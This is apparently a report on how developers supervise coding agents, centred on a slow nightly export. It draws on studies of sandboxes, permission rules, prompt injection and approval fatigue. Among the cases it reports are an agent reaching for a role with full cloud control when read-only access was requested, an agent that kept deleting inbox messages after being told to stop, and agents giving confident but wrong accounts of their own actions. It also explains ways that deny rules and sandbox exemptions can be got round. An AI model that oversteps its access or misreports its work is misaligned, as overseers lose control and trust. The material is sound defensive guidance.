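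Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect the numbers. The data also don't measure how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

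A developer can choose an approach, such as batching, without telling the agent which problem it should solve, so it makes sense to settle the goal before judging the options.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The share was 66 percent among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task and 40 percent among those who hadn't given that reason. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other companies to do the same. Training makes questions more likely, but a developer who needs a pause at a particular point should still request it, such as by writing "Ask me before you decide which exports count."

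Developers state some requirements only after they see the agent's work. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) recreates this with a simulated user who starts with an incomplete request and reveals the rest while reviewing the agent's plan and code. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, agents that performed better also needed fewer corrections. The benchmark works best with clear goals and has limited coverage of ambiguous tasks, so this is only weak evidence that clarification will matter less as agents improve. Even a much better agent would need to be told about requirements that nobody wrote down, such as a delivery deadline.

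### Context files as standing specification

Developers can put instructions that apply to every task in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, instead of repeating them. Claude Code loads its context file at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that include such a file, but experiments have found little evidence that these files help agents complete tasks.

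Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files. Context files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, but both drops could be due to chance. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 percent, which could also be due to chance, though they did significantly better than the generated ones. Context files increased the cost of running the agents by over 20 percent on average. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more, but overviews of the repository didn't help.

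In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories, with no context file, with the full file in the prompt, or with reference pages the agent could consult. Across the three conditions, Claude Code passed 53 to 56 percent of its runs and Codex passed 53 to 59 percent. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri estimated that it would have missed even a 30-point difference more than 40 percent of the time. In the near misses, he found mostly design or coding mistakes that the file couldn't have prevented.

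One of Khatri's repositories had a context file warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt on average. With the file in its prompt, it ran the suite 2.4 times and finished about 24 percent sooner. The pattern appeared in only a handful of tasks and only for Claude Code, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents follow specific instructions.

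Neither study shows whether context files help with vague requests. Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original issues too imprecise to test, so they had a language model rewrite them as detailed task descriptions. Khatri used the descriptions of finished pull requests. Both also measured success by whether the code passed tests, which may not cover the rules a team would put in a context file. The results are a good reason not to expect better code from a longer file, but we can infer little from them about a request like "The nightly export is slow."

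Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that agents need and can't already find in the README, the project's general introduction. For the export code, the file might need only three lines:

- Code that uses the word "feed" also exports customer orders. Include it in any work on exports.
- Customers' files must keep the same contents and row order. Ask before changing either.
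- The full test suite takes 40 minutes. Run only the export tests while working.

The agent would have learned about the feed from the first line, before running any of its 14 searches. The developer's meaning of "slow" still belongs in the request, because it may be different next time. Someone also has to keep the file current. If the customer with the feed moves to the main export and nobody removes the line, agents will keep looking for a feed that no longer exists.

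## Setting limits on what the agent may read and touch

A developer can ask the agent not to read or touch something, either in the request or in a context file. According to Anthropic, such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If the developer on the export team writes "Don't open the file with the production password", the agent will probably comply. A firmer limit has to come from the harness, the operating system or the database.

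Limits on reading matter even though reading doesn't change the codebase. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the prompt, so a password in a file goes to the company that runs the model and into the session log, and the agent may later copy it into a command or another file. Text from a web page, an outside package or a customer's message may also contain instructions that the model mistakes for the developer's, a problem known as prompt injection. Claude Code screens such material and warns the model when something looks suspicious, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the screening misses something, the harm depends on which files, passwords and connections the agent can reach.

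### A read-only phase

Before any edits, the developer can put the agent in a mode for exploring and planning. This prevents a premature fix, such as a new index before anyone has settled what "slow" means. Products differ in what they still allow in this mode:

- In Codex's read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands, according to OpenAI.
- Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits, but where auto mode is available, Anthropic lets the agent run any command that the classifier approves.
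- The coding assistant Continue removes the terminal but keeps every connected outside tool, according to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*.
- The data company Snowflake allows read-only commands and database queries that only fetch data, according to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

"Read-only" may apply only to the project's files. If the developer has connected a database tool to Continue, the agent could still use it while planning. Under Snowflake's rules, it could fetch customers' orders, and a heavy query could slow the database.

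The stricter versions make diagnosis harder, because the agent may have to run the export to find out which part is slow, and a timed run writes files. The protection also ends when the developer approves the plan, so the other limits should be in place by then.

### Which files the agent may read

In Claude Code, a deny rule for a path stops the agent's file tools from reading it. Deny rules override allow rules and apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. The developer can block every file whose name ends in .env except sample.env, so the agent can still learn which settings exist. A .claudeignore file has no effect, though some developers might expect it to work the same way.

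These rules cover shell commands less well. An agent can open a file with its file tools or through the shell, and the University of Vermont warns that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. Claude Code applies the deny rule to commands it recognizes, such as one that prints a named file, but not to a search of a whole folder that contains the file or a script that opens the file itself. Rules that block particular commands have a similar weakness, and Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary". These rules match the text of the command, and the agent can write the same command in another form.

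Blocking a file can also hide information the agent needs. If the settings for the customer feed are in the same file as the production password, denying access to that file makes the agent even more likely to miss the feed. The team would do better to move the password into a separate file and block only that file.

In a mode that shows permission prompts, a developer could instead decide whether to allow each action when the prompt appears. But 21 percent of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, the lowest figure for any of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

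### A separate branch or disposable copy

A branch protects the main version and takes almost no effort to create. A developer who wants to keep working while the agent runs can give it a worktree, a second folder for the same repository with its own branch checked out. Git doesn't copy ignored files into a new worktree, so a password in an ignored .env file won't be in the agent's folder. Without that file, someone has to supply test settings before the export will run.

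A worktree only partly separates the agent's work from the main folder. The two share the repository's stored history, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to most of that history so that the agent can commit. If the developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the saved rule also applies in every worktree of the repository. A full copy on a disposable virtual machine avoids both problems but takes longer to set up.

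None of these copies protects the database, because an agent that connects with the production password changes the same live tables whichever branch it is on.

### A sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate this from when the agent must ask for permission, because the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the agent intends. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. So a faulty test script can't delete files elsewhere on the computer, even if nobody read it first. Since the sandbox contains the damage, the developer can let most commands run inside it without prompts.

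Codex uses a sandbox by default for local work, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. When on, it lets commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. Commands can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files the developer hasn't listed as protected. The sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file tools, web tools or connected services. To cover those too, the developer can run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

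The main drawback of sandboxing is that some ordinary tools stop working. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it, even to an approved address. That is awkward for an export job that reads orders from a database. On Linux, a command can reach a server it started itself, so a script might be able to start a small test database and time the export against it.

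When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. This needs the developer's approval in Manual mode and the classifier's in auto mode, and a stricter setting forbids it. The developer can also permanently exempt a command from the sandbox, which lets it run with all of the developer's access. If an exempt command starts a script in the project folder, the agent can edit that script before running the command. If a component the sandbox requires isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox instead of refusing to start, and the developer may not realize it.

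### Network access

Blocking network access stops a command that can read a password from sending it directly to an outside server. It also keeps out some of the text that could carry injected instructions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network access as off by default in Codex's usual sandbox mode. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed domains, and the developer or the classifier must approve each new one. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

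An agent needs limits on both its network access and its file access. Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent could send out private keys if only its file access were restricted, and could alter the system to regain network access if only its network access were restricted.

Limiting network access hinders the agent whenever it installs a package, downloads documentation or runs a test that calls an outside service. A team can approve the addresses it uses often, but a broad approval weakens the limit. For example, anyone can host material on github.com, so if the team allows it, someone could use it to send data out. By default, Claude Code's sandbox checks only the name of the destination, not what the command sends. The list of allowed domains also doesn't limit the agent's own web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

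### Credentials scoped to the task

A sandbox on the developer's computer does not limit what a password permits on the company's database. If the agent only needs to measure query times, the team can give it a login for a test database, or for an account that can only read the orders table. A mistaken delete command would fail under the read-only account.

Someone has to create and maintain these accounts, and test data may not show the problem. An export that takes hours with 40 million orders could finish in seconds with a thousand. A read-only account on the live database gives realistic timings, but it still exposes customers' data and lets a heavy query slow everyone else down.

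A person should decide what the agent may read and touch. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only billing access, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

Claude Code's sandbox can also hide credentials from commands, but only the credentials the developer lists. It can instead give the command a placeholder, which a program outside the sandbox replaces with the real value when the command contacts an approved address. The command can then use the credential without receiving it. This works better for web services than for the export, because most database drivers can't use the connection where the swap happens.

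### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups limit the damage when the other measures fail, provided the agent can't delete them. If the production login can also delete the nightly backups, one bad command could destroy both the production data and the backups. The team should keep the backups under a separate account whose password isn't on the developer's computer.

Backups require storage and time to practice restoring the data. A backup from 2 a.m. won't contain orders customers placed later that morning, and restoring it can't undo the leak of a password or retract an incorrect file that a customer has already imported. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, 19 percent of the answers mentioned limiting or undoing damage, for example through rollback or sandboxes. That indicates what developers want, but it doesn't measure how well backups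 work.

### How limits erode

Developers tend to loosen limits that keep interrupting them. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule letting Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or start other commands. If both figures are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had a very broad one. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

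Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Some of these sessions may have run in containers, where Anthropic considers this mode acceptable, but the figures don't separate them.

One broad rule can weaken several limits. Suppose a developer who is timing an export gets tired of permission prompts and allows all Python commands. The rule stays in force for later sessions in the same repository. Outside auto mode, it also approves Python commands that the agent tries to rerun outside the sandbox. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the developer switches to another mode.

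Wu and colleagues found little sign in their survey that developers make up for greater autonomy with stronger limits. Of the respondents, 53 percent said they restricted agents' access. The researchers tested 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard, to see whether people who gave agents more autonomy in that activity were more likely to use the safeguard, and found no significant link in any of them. A sample this size could miss weak links, but in the same survey greater autonomy was linked to more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 pairings. Greater concern about a risk was not linked to the use of a safeguard in any of 80 pairings.

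Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent a lot of time on configuration, and one worked in a sandbox. Others left the settings as they found them, so the defaults matter a great deal. In a company, administrators can enforce deny rules and require the sandbox so that developers can't switch them off. Where Claude Code lets administrators lock the lists of exceptions, they need to do that too, or developers can still add their own.

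### Judging each action or removing access

Anthropic relies heavily on a model to judge each action. One argument for this is that the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, while uploading it to a public one may be a leak. A fixed rule against uploads would block both, but a classifier can check where the code is going. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while people answering prompts blocked 13.6 percent.

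The software developer Simon Willison accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11 percent, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He also doubts that any classifier could catch a harmful step that looks like a normal part of setting up a project. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

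Removing access works even if the model misjudges an action, but the team has to know in advance what could cause harm, and the task may need that access. A classifier can respond to dangers that nobody listed, but it will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions on high-stakes production changes, and describes a sandbox as an extra layer of defense for auto mode.

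For the export, Willison's approach is the better starting point. The team can name the production password in advance, and the agent doesn't need it to find a slow function or test a fix. The classifier is still useful for mistakes that are harder to predict, such as sending a report to the wrong place.

### The production password in the export case

A deny rule on the file with the password wouldn't be enough. The export program probably opens that file whenever it runs, so an agent that starts the export only to time it could connect to the live database without seeing the password.

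The developer should therefore replace the production password in the agent's copy of the project with a login for a test database. If the test database runs outside the sandbox, the developer can exempt one timing script from the sandbox and require approval for each run. Because the agent could edit that script, the developer needs to read it before approving each run. Nothing else in the export work should need the exemption.

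If the test data doesn't reproduce the slowness, the developer can run the export in production and give the agent a log of how long each step took, with customers' details removed. This takes the developer longer than handing over the password, but the agent gets the evidence it needs without being able to change an order.

If the agent has already opened the password file, the team should change the password, because blocking the file now won't remove the password from the prompt or the session log.

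## Checking the agent's findings and choosing among its options

Keeping the production password away from the agent protects the live orders, but the agent can still be wrong about the code. Its three options for the nightly export all depend on what it concluded from 31 files. The developer should check those conclusions before choosing an option, because a mistake is easiest to fix before the agent has edited anything.

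### What to ask for in the account

A good account gives someone else enough detail to check it. The developer can ask the agent to list:

- every search it ran, with the exact terms
- the files it opened, and the search results it didn't open
- the folders it never looked in
- each claim about the code, with the file and line that support it
- whether it observed each claim, in the code or in a command's output, or inferred it

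The search results the agent didn't open help explain why it missed something. *RepoNav* (2026), a paper on how agents navigate repositories, separates three steps: the relevant file has to turn up, and the agent has to inspect it and identify the right place. If the feed's file never turned up, the agent needs different search terms. If the file turned up but the agent skipped it, the developer can just tell the agent to open it.

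For the export, the main claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The export loads orders one at a time | Export file, line 88 | Observed |
| The date column has no index | File that defines the orders table, line 40 | Observed |
| Loading orders takes most of the night | None | Inferred |
| This function produces every customer's file | None | Inferred |

The agent's options depend heavily on the last two claims, and the agent has observed neither. An ordinary summary would probably make all four claims sound equally certain. The second claim is also uncertain, because the file in the repository shows only how the team defined the table, and someone may have added an index directly to the live database.

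The agent writes these lists itself, so they can be wrong too. Compaction may have removed its early searches from its context, or it may label a guess as an observation. The session log is a better record of what it searched and opened. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that 10 percent of the time, the agent was wrong about why it did something but sounded very confident. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites Bouzenia and Pradel's study of three agents, in which an agent's stated thought and its action disagreed in only 0.5 to 4.8 percent of steps. These mismatches correlated strongly with failure, so noticing one is a reason to look more closely.

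### Which claims to check first

Suppose the account contains 20 claims and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes an hour, so the developer picks five at random. If 2 of the 20 are wrong, the chance that all five are correct is:

*(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 0.55*

The developer has only a 45 percent chance of finding an error. Raising that chance above 90 percent would take 14 checks. These figures assume that checking a wrong claim always exposes the error. If a check exposes it only four times out of five, the chance falls from 45 to 37 percent.

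A random sample gives a fair estimate of how reliable the account is overall, but the developer mainly needs to know whether the plan is sound. If the plan rests on four claims and one of them is wrong, checking those four takes 12 minutes and finds the error, provided the checks work. A random sample of five claims would include the wrong one only 25 percent of the time. To identify the four, the developer can ask of each claim whether the plan would change if it were false. A wrong description of a logging function probably wouldn't matter, but if loading orders takes only a tenth of the night, there is little reason left to choose any of the three options.

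The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues checked more loosely, skimming the agent's output, explanations and summaries. One described doing "spot checks or high-level checks" for missing files. Skimming works best for someone who knows the codebase, but the interviewees also tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

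Checking the agent's stated claims can't reveal something it left out, and the feed doesn't appear in any of the 20 claims. The developer has to turn the possible omission into a claim to check, such as "This function produces every customer's file." That claim should be one of the first checked, because every option depends on it.

### Testing a claim

Another search is usually the quickest test, but it needs a different starting point, because repeating the agent's search for "export" would return the same files. Whatever the code calls it, an export has to get orders from somewhere and send a file to someone. A search for everything that reads the orders table or calls the delivery code would probably find a file that isn't among the agent's 31, even if the developer doesn't know to look for the word "feed". The search should include tests, which Qin and Xie count among the files a change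 can affect. It could still miss the feed if the feed reads a copy of the table and has its own delivery code.

Running the code can settle some claims that can't be settled by reading it. A timed run shows how much of the nightly job is spent loading orders. The developer can check the claim about completeness by comparing the output with what customers actually received. If 240 customers got a file last night and the function wrote 239, something else produced the remaining file. This comparison doesn't depend on guessing the right search term, but it covers only one night, so it would miss an export that runs at the end of each month.

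The developer can also give the question to a second agent in a new session, without the first agent's account. The prompt should avoid the first agent's wording, for example: "List every place that sends order data to a customer, whatever the code calls it." The developer then compares the two lists. A file that appears on only one is a good place to look next.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. If each agent has a 40 percent chance of missing the feed and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 16 percent of the time. But if the prompt leads both to search for "export", they will tend to miss it together, and the figure could be close to 40 percent.

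Using a different model to check an agent's findings probably helps. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on the same 500 coding tasks. Two agents using the same recent Claude model in different harnesses both succeeded or both failed on 85 to 93 percent of tasks. For two agents with the same harness but different models, the range was 47 to 88 percent. Some of that difference comes from pairing strong models with weak ones, which often get different results, so it doesn't measure how independent two good models would be.

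### How much of the relevant code agents find

Researchers usually measure exploration by recall, the share of the relevant code that the agent found, and precision, the share of what it found that was relevant. If four files matter to the export and the agent names five, including three of those four, its recall is 75 percent and its precision is 60 percent.

The four 2025 models in *ContextBench* covered less of the relevant code when the benchmark counted individual lines instead of whole files:

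| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

GPT-5 covered more of the relevant lines than any other model, but 70 percent of what it named was irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective but missed over two-thirds of the relevant lines. A developer reviewing an agent's account would notice the irrelevant code because it would make the account long. Omissions are easier to miss, since a short, tidy account may look like careful work.

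The models that covered more of the relevant files also solved more issues, though with only four models, this could simply mean that stronger models do both better. The number of searches was a poor guide to how well a model did. GPT-5 retrieved code about six times per task, around 119 lines each time, while Devstral 2 retrieved code 22 times, 12 lines each time. The benchmark also measures how much retrieved code an agent fails to carry into its final work, and this loss was 44 percent for Devstral 2 and 18 percent for GPT-5.

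Agents may do worse than this on private code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code did, and success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and 82 to 84 percent of the extra actions were spent exploring and locating code. On a separate set of questions about codebases, scores fell by only 0.75 to 4.64 points, but agents needed 18 to 43 percent more actions. The researchers conclude that agents rely substantially on familiar cues. This fits Mohammadi and colleagues' suspicion that models already know popular projects from training. However, the disguise might also make the code harder to follow for someone who had never seen it.

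A developer can get the agent to explore more by raising its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before acting. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined 143,209 runs. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31 actions per run at low effort and 54 at the highest setting they tested. Roughly 13 of the 23 extra actions were exploring and reading. Badertdinov and Golubev counted actions but didn't check whether the extra reading reached the right code, so higher effort is worth trying on the export but doesn't replace the search for the feed.

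Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved almost the same share of tasks. In 58 of the pairs, the two agents differed on at least three of six measures of how they worked, such as the share of actions spent exploring. When the researchers split one agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed on three or more measures less than 1 percent of the time. A developer can therefore learn little from a benchmark score about how thoroughly an agent explores.

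### Does exploring more lead to better results?

Agents that read before they edit tend to succeed more often. Across the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, success rate correlated positively with how late an agent made its first edit (0.68) and negatively with how much it edited in the first 10 steps (−0.78). One agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15 percent of the tasks, while agents with Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved almost 80 percent.

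Claude Opus 4.5 is also a much better model, so these correlations don't show that making an agent wait would help it. The agents didn't seem to adapt their approach to the task. Some always read first, and others edited early whether the fix was large or small. If an agent starts editing straight away, the developer has some reason to doubt the result, but an agent that reads for a while may just be following its usual routine.

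The length of a run is even harder to interpret. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that longer runs often signal failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção saw the same pattern when they compared each agent's failures with its successes. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44 steps against about 40 for the failures. The first pattern probably arises because hard tasks take more steps and agents fail at them more often.

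Many failures happen after the agent has found the right code. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analyzed 16,758 runs. In two of the three harnesses they studied, 60 to 69 percent of the failures came from agents that had reached and edited the correct functions but produced a faulty fix. Those agents were working from written issues, which often contain clues about where to look. With a request as vague as "The nightly export is slow", more of the failures may come from not finding the right code.

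Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small change to one file but that none of the 19 agents solved. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. The researchers attribute the failures in 10 of the tasks to poor judgment about where in the design to intervene. One task involved matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution on some screens. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The agent understood the doubling and edited four files to prevent it, but the accepted fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Some of the agents' fixes may have been reasonable but failed the benchmark's tests. Even so, a developer could confirm all of an agent's findings and still get a poor set of options.

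### How a set of options can mislead

The agent based all three of its options for the export on the idea that loading orders takes most of the night. Suppose the export actually spends one hour loading orders and four hours delivering files. An index that makes loading 10 times as fast would save 54 minutes, and batching the queries would shorten only that same hour. The developer could spend a long time comparing these options without asking about the four hours of delivery.

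The agent also didn't suggest leaving the code alone. If customers need their files by 8 a.m. and the last one arrives at 7:30, there may be nothing to fix. The team could also start the job two hours earlier, or undo a recent change if the export only became slow last month. A request like "See what you can do" probably encourages an agent to propose building something.

If the agent recommends one option, this can influence how the developer sees the others. Psychologists call this anchoring, where an initial suggestion pulls later judgments toward it. An index will look sensible next to a queue that needs new background workers, even if neither addresses the real delay. It's unclear how strongly anchoring affects developers who work with agents, but it is easy to reduce. Before reading the options, the developer can write down what matters most, such as the deadline and upkeep, and ask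 the agent to leave out its recommendation at first.

Some questions that can expose these problems are:

- **What do all the options assume?** For the export, they assume that loading orders is slow and that one function produces every file.
- **What happens if we change nothing, or only change the schedule?** The answer depends on when customers need their files, which the agent can't find in the code.
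- **How much time could each option save at most?** The agent needs a timed run to answer this.
- **What result would make you drop your recommendation?** If loading orders takes less than an hour, the index isn't worth much.
- **What would each option leave unfixed, and how would we undo it?** Batching the main export leaves the feed as it was. Removing an index is usually easier than removing a queue that other code has started to use.

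The agent will probably answer all of these questions fluently, so the most useful answers are ones the developer can check. For example, the developer can check "loading orders took 61 of 300 minutes last night" and use it to rule out an option, whereas "the index should help considerably" adds very little.

Including the feed also changes the comparison, because an index could speed up both paths if both look up orders by date, whereas the agent would need to batch the queries in each path separately. If nobody has timed the export yet, it may be best to postpone all three options until someone has.

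### How developers build plans

Park and colleagues studied 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, containing 12,912 comments, to learn how developers plan work with agents. Some developers drafted a plan themselves and had an agent stress-test it for things they had missed. Others had the agent interview them before it wrote a plan. One asked two models for separate plans, let each borrow ideas from the other, then had the better planner merge the plans and the other model check the result. Another had Claude write the plan and Codex criticize it, passing the criticism back to Claude until the two models agreed.

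Criticism from another model is most useful when that model can search the code. If Codex sees only a plan for "the nightly export", it has no reason to suspect that a feed exists, and the two models could agree on a plan that omits the feed. Models can also agree just because one adopted the other's position.

Many of the developers set boundaries in the plan by listing non-goals, things the agent should not do, such as rewriting a particular part of the code. One wrote a "change contract" that named the allowed files, the expected behavior and what the agent must not touch. Others included an example of the result they wanted or pseudocode, a rough outline of the program in ordinary language. One recommended defining the end of the task in a single line, such as "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes".

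A short plan for the export could use several of these:

- **Goal:** Every customer's file arrives by 6 a.m.
- **Non-goals:** Don't add a new service or change the contents or row order of any file.
- **Allowed files:** The export code, the feed code and one script that adds the index.
- **Done:** A timed run meets the deadline, and every file matches the one from before the change.

A list of allowed files depends on the accuracy of the account it is based on. If the developer had written this list before discovering the feed, it would have kept the agent out of the feed's code, and the agent could have followed the plan perfectly and still left that customer's file slow. The developer should therefore check the account first and let the agent request another file if it finds a good reason.

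Some of the Reddit users said careful planning let agents run for days without interruption or finish in one pass. Park and colleagues didn't test these claims but suggest that future studies examine whether more planning reduces later corrections. People in threads with a lot of discussion about supervision may also plan more than most developers do.

### Do developers read plans more carefully than permission prompts?

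According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people examine plans more closely and often approve permission prompts by reflex. That seems likely, since plans appear less often and cover decisions developers care about.

But the right number of rejections also differs between permission prompts and plans. Most permission prompts concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many decisions, any of which could be a reason to send it back, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to improve it. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues described repeatedly revising the plan with AI until satisfied. If every plan eventually gets approved, a 39 percent rejection rate means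 about two rejections for every three approvals, which could just be ordinary editing.

The two percentages also don't account for how often each decision comes up. In sessions with one plan and 100 permission prompts, users would reject an average of 0.39 plans and three prompts. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful or have harder tasks. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts a rejection or whether both figures come from the same users.

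Neither figure measures whether people rejected the right things. Anthropic has better evidence for permission prompts, because it planted dangerous commands in an experiment and found that testers approved most of them. A similar experiment could plant a false claim in a plan, such as "this function produces every customer's file", and count how many developers notice. Without one, we know that people push back on 39 percent of plans, but not how many errors they miss in the other 61 percent.

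### What approving a plan means

A plan is unlikely to capture everything the developer wants. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." Adding detail helps up to a point, but a plan that specified every choice would take about as long to write as the code.

A developer who has approved an agent's plan still has to check the finished change against it. Several of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged the agent's work largely by the quality of its plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. But if the approved plan was to speed up an export by adding an index, the agent may have changed other things too, or the export may be no faster.

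The objection is less convincing as a reason to skip planning. Even an incomplete plan can show that the agent has overlooked the feed or intends to build a queue nobody wants, and the developer can correct either mistake in a sentence. Once the agent has made the edits, the same correction could mean throwing away the work. For a small change that is easy to undo, reading the diff may be quicker than reviewing a plan.

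When approving a plan, the developer can state what the approval covers. For the export, the developer might write, "Add the index on the test database and time both exports. Stop if the index saves less than 30 minutes or if you need to change any other file." The agent can then start work without treating the approval as permission to solve the problem some other way.

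## Supervising the agent's actions while it works

Suppose the developer has approved the plan to add an index on the test database and time both exports. The agent may now run for 20 minutes and issue dozens of commands, and any of them could go beyond the plan. If the test database refuses a connection, for example, the agent might look for another login that works. The developer can supervise the run in four ways:

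| Arrangement | What the developer does | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Answers a prompt before every edit or command | Attention drops as prompts accumulate |
| Watch and interrupt | Follows the output and stops the run if needed | A bad command can finish first |
| Confirm at milestones | Checks the work at a few set points | Damage can happen between them |
| Let a classifier decide | Steps in when the classifier keeps blocking actions | The classifier misjudges what the developer authorized |

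Watching the agent works best when it goes wrong slowly, such as by starting to build a queue nobody asked for. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* In the survey, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary, and 40 percent said they let it run with little monitoring, so some do both.

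Watching is less useful against a single bad command, because it can finish within a second. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. People also have to know when to look. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had eight people try commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel. Six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over from the agent.

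### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic compared having people approve each action with letting a classifier decide. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

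The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
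| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring each command to pass both checks would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Blocking those six would have meant someone answering every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116, or 5 percent) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 15 percent). If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognize too, which makes an inattentive person a poor backup for it.

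Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' drop is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as permission prompts accumulate. However, testers who got that far may have been faster and less careful from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

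Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early on, testers approved roughly 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts would not have prevented most of the failures. The testers may not have read the commands, or may have read them and assumed that the commands couldn't do any harm in a study.

### How well the experiment represents real work

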